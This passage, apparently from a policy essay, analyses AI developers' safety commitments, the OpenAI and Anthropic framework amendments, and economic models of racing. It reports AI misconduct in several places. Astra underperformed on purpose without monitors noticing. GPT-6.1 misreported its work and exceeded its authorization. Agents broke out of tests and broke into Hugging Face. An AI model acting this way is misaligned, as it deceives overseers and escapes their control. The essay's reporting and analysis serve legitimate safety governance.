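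The pause disrupted major work but was only partial. On August 18, OpenAI said that much of its work on Astra was still waiting for more secure systems and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run in late August. It released Astra, which had by then been confirmed as Critical, 27 days after announcing the pause.

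No one at OpenAI publicly argued against waiting. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher there, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". As in Strotz's model, the same person held both positions: Altman wanted to release the model and agreed to delay it. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), he wrote, "Given its cyber capabilities, we need a little longer to do this safely," and added that he hoped it would not take too long.

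Altman also had short-term reasons to wait. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Because resignations can come within days, the risk of them could sway even a doer.

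### What OpenAI accepted when it released Astra

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra at first, starting with businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The evidence on Astra's behavior was mostly reassuring. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

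However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors did not detect the underperformance. So OpenAI was relying partly on a safeguard it knew was becoming less dependable, and a low count of flags is less reassuring as a result.

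OpenAI disclosed this weakness and judged the remaining risk acceptable. A planner who gave later harm its full weight might have agreed, or might have waited for better monitors. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched 25 days earlier. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was sometimes dishonest about what it had and had not done. It also continued working without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

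*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting on its work. She did not mention a capability threshold. The bar was OpenAI's own alignment standard, so the company cancelled a launch that no published trigger is known to have blocked. The news came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

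OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but in September 2026 it sided with the researchers over GPT-6.1. One explanation is that the company learned from its mistake and kept its promise to let bad behavior block a launch, as a regretful planner would. The researchers also had stronger evidence, because GPT-6.1 had done badly on alignment tests, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression.

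But even a shortsighted company might have canceled GPT-6.1. Customers would soon notice an assistant that misreported its work or exceeded its instructions, so much of the harm to OpenAI would have come quickly. Another scandal after Hugging Face would have been especially damaging. OpenAI also had less to lose by canceling, since it was already selling a strong model and expected its next ones to be more capable. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but weaker evidence that it would do so when the danger is distant and the model is much better than anything it already sells.

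Lasting change would be more persuasive. NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years after Challenger and redesigned the joints. But in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after growing used to a different defect, foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the spacecraft.

OpenAI has delayed other models for different reasons. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for the second time. Altman said the company needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to check them before release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks in 2026 after the US government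 raised concerns about cybersecurity. Because that delay resulted from outside pressure, it is poor evidence of self-control.

### The cases nobody hears about

These cases cannot show how often developers override their triggers, because companies have reasons to hide both breaches and delays. A breach is embarrassing and may be illegal. A delay may worry investors or reveal to rivals that a model has problems. If the company never announced a launch date, outsiders will not notice that it has moved.

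Bad news about AI tests can take a long time to become public. In early 2023, Microsoft said that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. It later denied using GPT-4 in those tests, then confirmed that it had. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organizations, starting as early as April 2026, during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The public learned of this months later, around the time of OpenAI's disclosures.

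The law does not always require disclosure. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did about the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

Even a voluntary investigation can be narrow. OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, six days at its offices. They could investigate only the attack on Hugging Face, not the agents' earlier escapes or what happened after OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI also did not let them use the model mainly responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The excluded material might have helped show why staff let the evaluation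 continue.

The known cases of held-back launches are a biased sample, because developers are more likely to publicize the ones that make them look good. OpenAI announced the Astra pause itself, which made the company look careful. It confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 only after a newspaper had reported it. Other developers may have canceled models without anyone finding out.

Selective reporting can reverse the apparent pattern. Suppose developers breach their safety triggers 10 times and delay launches for safety 40 times. If half of the breaches and a tenth of the delays become public, outsiders see 5 breaches and 4 delays, and conclude that developers usually give in. If those proportions are swapped, they see 1 breach and 20 delays, and conclude that developers almost always honor their triggers.

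METR has collected 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With a similar record of release decisions, including launches that developers postponed or abandoned, researchers could estimate how often developers follow their own safety triggers.

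## When company leaders rewrite the trigger

Company leaders can also avoid a safety trigger by changing it before a model reaches it. Nobody then has to break a rule or argue about a test score. Deployment teams cannot do this. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, leadership approves changes to the framework. The planner-doer model assumes that whoever writes the rules wants the same thing before and after temptation arrives. The history of these amendments is the best public evidence on whether company leaders do.

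### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The early versions relied on AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards required for models of a certain ability.

Under the 2023 version, a model that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy itself without human help would have needed Level 3 protections. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further and speed up preparations, but would not automatically have to strengthen safeguards.

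There was a sensible case for the change. Level 3 mainly protected against misuse and theft, and misuse filters do little about a model that acts on its own inside the company. But models were getting closer to the old threshold. A week after the change, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, though no public evidence shows that this model would have crossed the old threshold.

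The next revision, in March 2025, mostly added detail. Anthropic created another threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons and split its threshold for AI research into two.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before the Level 3 protections took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have, or can get, lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights. These insiders are among the people best placed to steal the weights, but they are also very hard to stop, so the narrower standard may have been the realistic one. Anthropic could have kept the requirement and announced that it would meet it late. Because it changed the text instead, it could declare the whole standard met on launch day.

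### What version 3.0 removed and added

The largest revision came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

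In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI compare the old and new texts in detail. They say Anthropic weakened its promises about the future but did not lower any protection already in place. For example, security good enough to stop theft by a state went from a requirement to an industry recommendation.

Anthropic also dropped the nearer of its two thresholds for automated AI research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept the other threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

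In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering public models and some internal ones. It also promised outside review of some Risk Reports, but only under narrow conditions that no model met at the time.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected, especially in biology, where laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve.

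### The revisions since February

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 8. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, it rewrote two important thresholds, making some parts of each stricter and others looser.

The AI research threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

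The extra route makes the threshold easier to reach, but Anthropic also changed the baseline. In February it compared the pace of progress with that of 2018 to 2024. By July it was using the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. The new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach if human researchers had a period of especially fast progress.

For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the February threshold concerned harm far beyond that of COVID-19. The July threshold is stricter in that it starts at harm comparable to COVID-19. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a project would otherwise need, whereas significantly helping a capable team used to be enough.

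These changes affect launches less than they would have a year earlier, because crossing either threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stopping. The company also has less reason to define the thresholds in its own favor.

Other revisions dealt with oversight, including the informal channel for staff questions and the narrower access to full Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists changes to governance and review.

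### Karnofsky's case for a different kind of rule

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it mainly as a better design. In 2024, before he joined Anthropic, he wrote a report recommending safety triggers in the form of if-then commitments.

One of his arguments is that the old policy contained goals nobody could meet. The highest security level described by RAND, a research organization, would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible". If a rule requires a company to install a safeguard or stop, and nobody can build the safeguard, the company has to stop, which the people who wrote the rule may not have intended.

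Karnofsky also argues that rigid rules misdirect effort. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could run code and use computers. Rules written years ahead will list some safeguards that turn out to matter little and omit others that matter a lot, and staff will work on the listed ones. His example was the attention that Anthropic's security staff gave to limits on outgoing data.

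He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. Invented numbers can illustrate why. If hard work raises a team's chance of meeting a target from 20 to 70 percent, the team has good reason to work hard. If hard work might raise the chance only from 0 to 2 percent because the target is nearly impossible, or from 95 to 99 percent because it is very easy, the extra effort hardly seems worthwhile.

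There is a little evidence that this works. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants combined in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find. It had "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, so the early finish might mean that the team worked well or that the goal was easy.

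Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making such goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This comes close to a ban on overriding by amendment, but it applies only to the Roadmap. The February revision would have been hard to justify under this rule, because one of Anthropic's main reasons for the revision was that it might be unable to achieve the old safeguards.

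Karnofsky's design arguments are good reasons to be flexible about *which* safeguards a trigger requires, but much weaker reasons to drop the pause. Anthropic could have promised to halt until it had a strong argument that a model was safe, without specifying what the argument would contain. It recommends something like this to the industry as a whole. It didn't make the promise alone because it believed that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

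### A promise its author can change

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, replied that Anthropic had never really committed itself. If a company can change its promise to pause whenever it likes, it will pause only if its leaders think pausing is a good idea, and nobody had written that condition down. Yet Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. They used the same image of Odysseus at the mast that economists use for self-control. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also criticized Anthropic for abandoning what people had understood as a commitment.

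Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had tied itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for that impression, but he denies having shared it. He says a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and looked to regulation to make the commitments stick. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made an important decision because of a promise.

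The critics are more convincing on one point. The company called its policy a living document, so readers should have expected new thresholds and better tests, but they had less reason to expect it to remove the part that said "otherwise we stop". Habryka's account of what employees told him depends on his memory, but Karnofsky's concession makes it believable.

Williams and Freund point out that the old text already had a footnote allowing Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival raced ahead without equivalent ones. So the company could have kept its pause commitment on paper and used the footnote later. They think this would have been worse, because Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

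Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They still have many complaints. A company that publishes a report admitting to unacceptable risk and then launches anyway will not attract the scrutiny, and perhaps the regulators, that breaking a pause commitment would. Other developers may copy the weaker promises without the added openness, and Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

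They were less troubled than some by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would honor it. Their doubt softens their criticism of the amendment but supports Habryka's case. If informed observers did not expect a company to obey its trigger, the trigger did little to bind it.

### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI finished one major revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another in August 2026. The original, from December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a simpler system with two levels, High and Critical, and a separate judgment of whether safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It had never rated a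 model above medium for persuasion, so that category was not blocking a release.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version "clearly better but underspecified". One improvement was that OpenAI now dealt prominently with misaligned models inside the company, which the old framework had covered in a single sentence.

That improvement later led to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote the stricter rule before it had placed any model at the High level, then read the rule narrowly when it had such a model to launch. OpenAI also promised to clarify the wording, so its reinterpretation was likely to become an amendment.

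The rewrite that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 appears to go in the other direction. By then, OpenAI had adopted an if-then rule that was not in its framework. When its monitors find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On-call staff had no such rule in June, when they allowed the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in to continue.

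OpenAI has published a good deal since August, but apparently no new framework. On September 1 it judged Astra under the old one. On September 28 it argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards on site. Two days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections from training to release.

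OpenAI has therefore tightened its practice faster than its framework. This is reassuring about its current intentions. But until it publishes the new version, outsiders can hold it only to the 2025 one, and OpenAI itself says a broader approach is necessary.

### How a farsighted leader can abandon a plan

Strotz attributed broken plans to changes in how people weigh the future. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, that even a perfectly farsighted planner who learns nothing new can abandon a plan.

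In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses. Suppose houses on the plain are worth 30 more to their owners than houses elsewhere, defenses cost the public 100, and undefended houses would suffer 150 of flood damage. With no houses, the total is 0. With houses and defenses it is 30 − 100 = −70, and with houses and no defenses it is 30 − 150 = −120. Once the houses exist, the government does better to build the defenses. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

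A safety trigger can fail for the same reason, because some of its benefits come before it applies. Anthropic hoped that its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. A credible promise to pause may also attract cautious researchers and reassure governments. A leader who later drops the promise keeps many of these benefits.

Suppose that a developer loses 80 by halting development and values avoiding the harm at 60. Halting alone is then a net loss of 20. But if a promise to halt earns trust worth 50 beforehand, making and keeping the promise is worth 50 − 20 = 30. When the trigger applies, the developer already has that trust, so its leader can gain 20 by amending the rule. The leader would keep the rule only if they expected to lose more than 20 in future trust by amending it.

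Learning and myopia would produce the same amendment. A leader may have expected halting to avoid harm worth 100, then learned from better tests that it avoids only 60. Or the leader may be myopic, valuing the harm at 100 when the launch is far off and at 60 when it is near.

| Why the leader drops a halt that costs 80 | Value of the harm avoided, in advance | Value when the trigger applies | Who has reason to object |
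|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia, as in Strotz | 100 | 60 | The leader's own earlier self |
| A promise that has already paid off, as in Kydland and Prescott | 60 | 60 | People who relied on the promise |
| Learning | 100 | 60, on new evidence | Nobody who accepts the evidence |

Outsiders see only the amendment, which looks the same in all three cases, but the objections to it are more informative. After the February revision, the loudest objections came from people who say they relied on the promise, as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict. Karnofsky, who had publicly favored such commitments before he led the revision, says his view never changed.

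### Judging the amendments

To tell an honest update from an override, it helps to know whether the developer had new evidence, whether it changed the rule before the rule became hard to follow, and whether it tightened any requirements as well as loosening others.

| Amendment | New evidence | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: autonomy checkpoint | A year of experience with the tests | A week before an upgraded model | Looser on autonomy |
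| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders excluded | No public finding that insiders were less dangerous | Eight days before the standard applied | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause removed | Some, mostly about tests and governments | Before the higher thresholds, but with pressure building | Looser on halting, stricter on disclosure |
| Anthropic, by July 2026: two thresholds redefined | Experience with the February wording | After the cost of crossing them had fallen | Both |
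| OpenAI, April 2025: framework simplified | Sixteen months of use | Before any model was High | Both |
| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | After both | Stricter so far |

The exclusion of insiders is the hardest change to justify. Anthropic may have learned how difficult it would be to protect against them, but that difficulty is not evidence about the danger the rule addressed. Loosening a rule because it has proved hard to follow is close to the definition of an override. The practical effect was limited, since the rest of the Level 3 protections went ahead.

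The February revision is harder to judge. Anthropic had learned that its tests were inconclusive and that governments were moving slowly, but other reasons were older. RAND published its security report in 2024, so it was already known before 2026 that the highest security level was nearly impossible to reach. Inconclusive tests are also a poor argument for removing the pause, because uncertainty about a danger can equally justify more caution.

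Anthropic says that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that no rival had yet forced the choice on it. Changing a rule in advance is more honest than changing it just before a launch. But it also avoids the embarrassment of a breach, and Karnofsky has described the pressure the company already felt over what it would have to declare. An executive who sees a burdensome trigger coming has the same motive to remove it as one who has already reached it.

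Added disclosure does not cancel out a lost commitment. A company could add ten easy duties, remove one demanding one, and claim to be stricter overall. The additions count for more if they burden the company, as Risk Reports do when they give critics new material.

Anthropic removed the pause commitment largely because keeping it would have been too damaging, so the change was an override, made by amending the rule openly and giving reasons. The best defense is that keeping the commitment would have harmed the world as well as Anthropic. If a lone pause makes everyone less safe, the old rule was a mistake and the company was right to correct it. Whether it does depends on how rivals would behave, which neither the design arguments nor the evidence about tests can settle.

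### The missing steady planner

In Thaler and Shefrin's model, only the doer is tempted and the planner's preferences stay fixed, so a planner who loosens a rule must have learned something. Some of the amendments fit this model, especially OpenAI's in 2025 and parts of Anthropic's in 2026. The exclusion of insiders fits Strotz's model better, because the leaders who had written the standard relaxed it just as it was about to apply to them. The removal of the pause fits Kydland and Prescott's theory, in which nobody is shortsighted, at least as well as it fits the other two.

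The planner-doer model also predicts that the people who wrote a rule will resist those who want to escape it. At Anthropic, a longtime advocate of if-then commitments led the work of removing one, after spending a year arguing for the change. The model would be easy to defend if impatient colleagues had overruled him.

These leaders can act on safety concerns even when no rule forces them to. Anthropic announced a pause on November 30, 2026, nine months after it dropped its pause commitment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes principles for AI legislation. He argues that the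 size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

A published rule may have played some part. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Public alarm and the company's approaching stock market listing may also have mattered. A pause on general release does not stop a developer from training new models or using them internally.

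Even so, myopia alone doesn't easily explain the announcement. The leaders had removed their own obligation to pause, but they chose to pause anyway while investors were watching. They look more like a planner who prefers to decide case by case than one who has lost control.

Anthropic may soon adopt a firmer rule. Its October roadmap says that rules about releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce such a framework by mid-January. In the planner-doer model, a planner who regrets an override restores the old rule. If the new framework specifies when Anthropic must slow down, it will restore part of what the company removed in February, although Anthropic has so far presented that removal as an improvement, not a lapse.

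## How rivals change the decision

The planner-doer model does not include rivals. Yet Anthropic dropped its pause commitment largely because it expected that other developers might keep going. If the launch example included a second developer, even a perfectly farsighted leader may override a safety trigger.

### The launch example with a second developer

In the original example, launching without safeguards earns 100 but carries a 5 percent chance of a later loss of 4,000, and waiting earns 70. Suppose a rival has a similar model ready. Launching still earns 100 whatever the rival does, but waiting earns 70 only if the rival also waits. If the rival launches and takes most of the customers, waiting earns 20.

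The loss is a disaster that hurts both companies and the public, whichever company causes it. Its chance is 5 percent if one developer launches and 6 percent if both do, because a second dangerous model adds little once the first is available. A developer that counts the whole loss, including the public's share, faces these values:

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 70 | 20 − 200 = −180 |
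| Developer launches | 100 − 200 = −100 | 100 − 240 = −140 |

The developer should wait if the rival waits but launch if the rival launches, because waiting would then give up 80 in earnings and reduce the expected loss by only 40. This developer gives the future its full weight and has no doer to restrain, yet it breaches its trigger when the rival launches. It would do so again in the same position, although it would much rather that both companies had waited.

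Developers usually have to decide before they know what a rival will do. This developer should wait unless it thinks the rival is more than 81 percent likely to launch. So competition can justify an override only when the developer is fairly sure the rival will launch.

### When other people bear most of the loss

A developer may count only the part of the loss that falls on itself. The smaller that part is, the more attractive launching becomes.

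| Share of the loss each developer bears | Both wait | Launch alone | Wait while the rival launches | Both launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | −100 | −180 | −140 |
| 20% | 70 | 60 | −20 | 52 |
| 14% | 70 | 72 | −8 | 66.4 |
| 10% | 70 | 80 | 0 | 76 |

When each developer bears more than 15 percent of the loss, each does best by matching the other. But the smaller a developer's share, the less likely its rival's launch needs to be before it should launch too. A developer that counts the whole loss should launch if it thinks its rival is more than 81 percent likely to launch. For one that bears a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 12 percent.

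Between 12.5 and 15 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by launching, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither launched. A binding agreement to wait would therefore help both.

Below 12.5 percent, each company would rather both launch than both wait. At 10 percent, each gains 6 if both launch instead of waiting, while the expected loss to everyone else rises by 192. The companies would have no reason to sign an agreement to wait, so any pressure to wait has to come from outside.

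### Why myopia and self-interest look alike

Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. In the launch example, a farsighted developer that bears a tenth of the loss values launching alone at 80 and waiting at 70. A myopic developer that bears the whole loss, but gives it a tenth of its proper weight because it comes later, assigns the same values, so the two make the same choice against every rival.

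The decision depends only on the product of the two fractions. A developer that bears half the loss and counts its share at a fifth of its full weight also behaves as if the loss were a tenth of its size. So someone who sees only which models a company launches can't tell whether its leaders are shortsighted, indifferent to outsiders, or a little of both.

The two explanations, myopia and externality, make different predictions if we change when the harm arrives or who bears it. If a court could make the developer pay the whole loss years later, a farsighted company would start to wait, but a myopic one would still launch. If the harm arrived the same week but fell entirely on strangers, a myopic company that cared about strangers would avoid it, but a farsighted, selfish one would not. AI developers spend heavily in pursuit of profits that are years away, which suggests that externality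 is the larger part of the problem.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of competition between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

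A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, they take every precaution.

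With μ at 1.5 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Five teams choose 0.3, and the chance rises to 70 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 40 percent for five.

More information raises the chance of disaster. The chance doubles to 50 percent if the two hostile teams each learn their own skill, and rises to about 52 percent if they also learn each other's. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

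Wanting to win is enough to make the teams in this model skimp on safety, even though none of them is myopic and none escapes the disaster. But the result depends on how bad it is to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries and argues that self-interest can lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

As a hypothetical example, suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, but an AI it builds while racing has only an 85 percent chance of being safe. A win with a safe AI is worth 1, a win with an unsafe one is worth 0, and the rival's AI is assumed to be safe. If the loser gets nothing, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and pausing is worth 0.5, so the country races. If the loser gets 60 percent of what the winner gets, racing is worth 0.595 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.775 and pausing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,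 so the country pauses.

### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers would not hold back, however bad the possible disaster. If a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, each side faces it whether or not that side races, so it doesn't affect the choice between racing and holding back.

The launch example nearly has this property when the rival launches, because the developer's own launch adds only one percentage point of risk. A fully farsighted developer would wait only if the loss exceeded 8,000, twice its actual size. If its own launch added no risk, it would launch however large the loss was.

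But the argument holds only if the rival will launch regardless. If the rival waits, the developer's own launch creates the entire 5 percent risk, and any loss above 600 is enough to make the developer wait. A leader who says "the danger is there whatever we do" is assuming that the rival will launch, and that may be wrong.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, whereas real developers watch one another and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can improve its AI. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

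The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is and on two numbers from the firms' accounts: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one figure, the effective hazard.

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing.
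- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is stable, and permanent racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer pacing. Against a rival determined to race, a leader that slows down for a while gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, and one that races immediately gets 0.3448. Slowing down alone is therefore a mistake, though the difference is small.

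Patience makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race. Myopia and competition can therefore reinforce each other, because a developer with a strong doer is a less reliable partner in restraint, which gives its rivals more reason to race. The effect disappears if the hazard stays the same no matter how far AI gets ahead of safety research.

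Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the newer model. If firms can hide new AI systems before release, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rivals react. In the middle range of danger, pacing may then survive only if the delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their 2013 model, where ignorance was safer because teams could not punish a rival for cheating. Developers can respond to rivals because they revise their plans every few months, so the newer model seems closer to their situation.

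### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the effect of competition. In its scenario, whose figures are not forecasts, three AI developers go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In a race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

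Developers in the model hurry because they want their profits sooner, because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because each wants to beat the others. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. The first two reasons can explain why a developer would refuse a delay that would lower the hazard by up to 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the effect to the desire to beat the others.

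That does not rule out myopia, because the model assumes patient developers who discount the future by only 0.25 percent a month. Counting only a third of the danger triples this rate to 0.75 percent. By the same arithmetic, developers with a discount rate of about 2.8 percent a month, or nearly 40 percent a year, would race equally fast with no prize to compete for. Gan shows how strong the contest must be if developers are patient, but we can't infer from the speed of the race that they are patient.

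The result for a single developer's restraint is firmer. If one of the three adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the danger remains. This supports Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would achieve less than a rule for everyone, but it also suggests that a lone pause would help somewhat.

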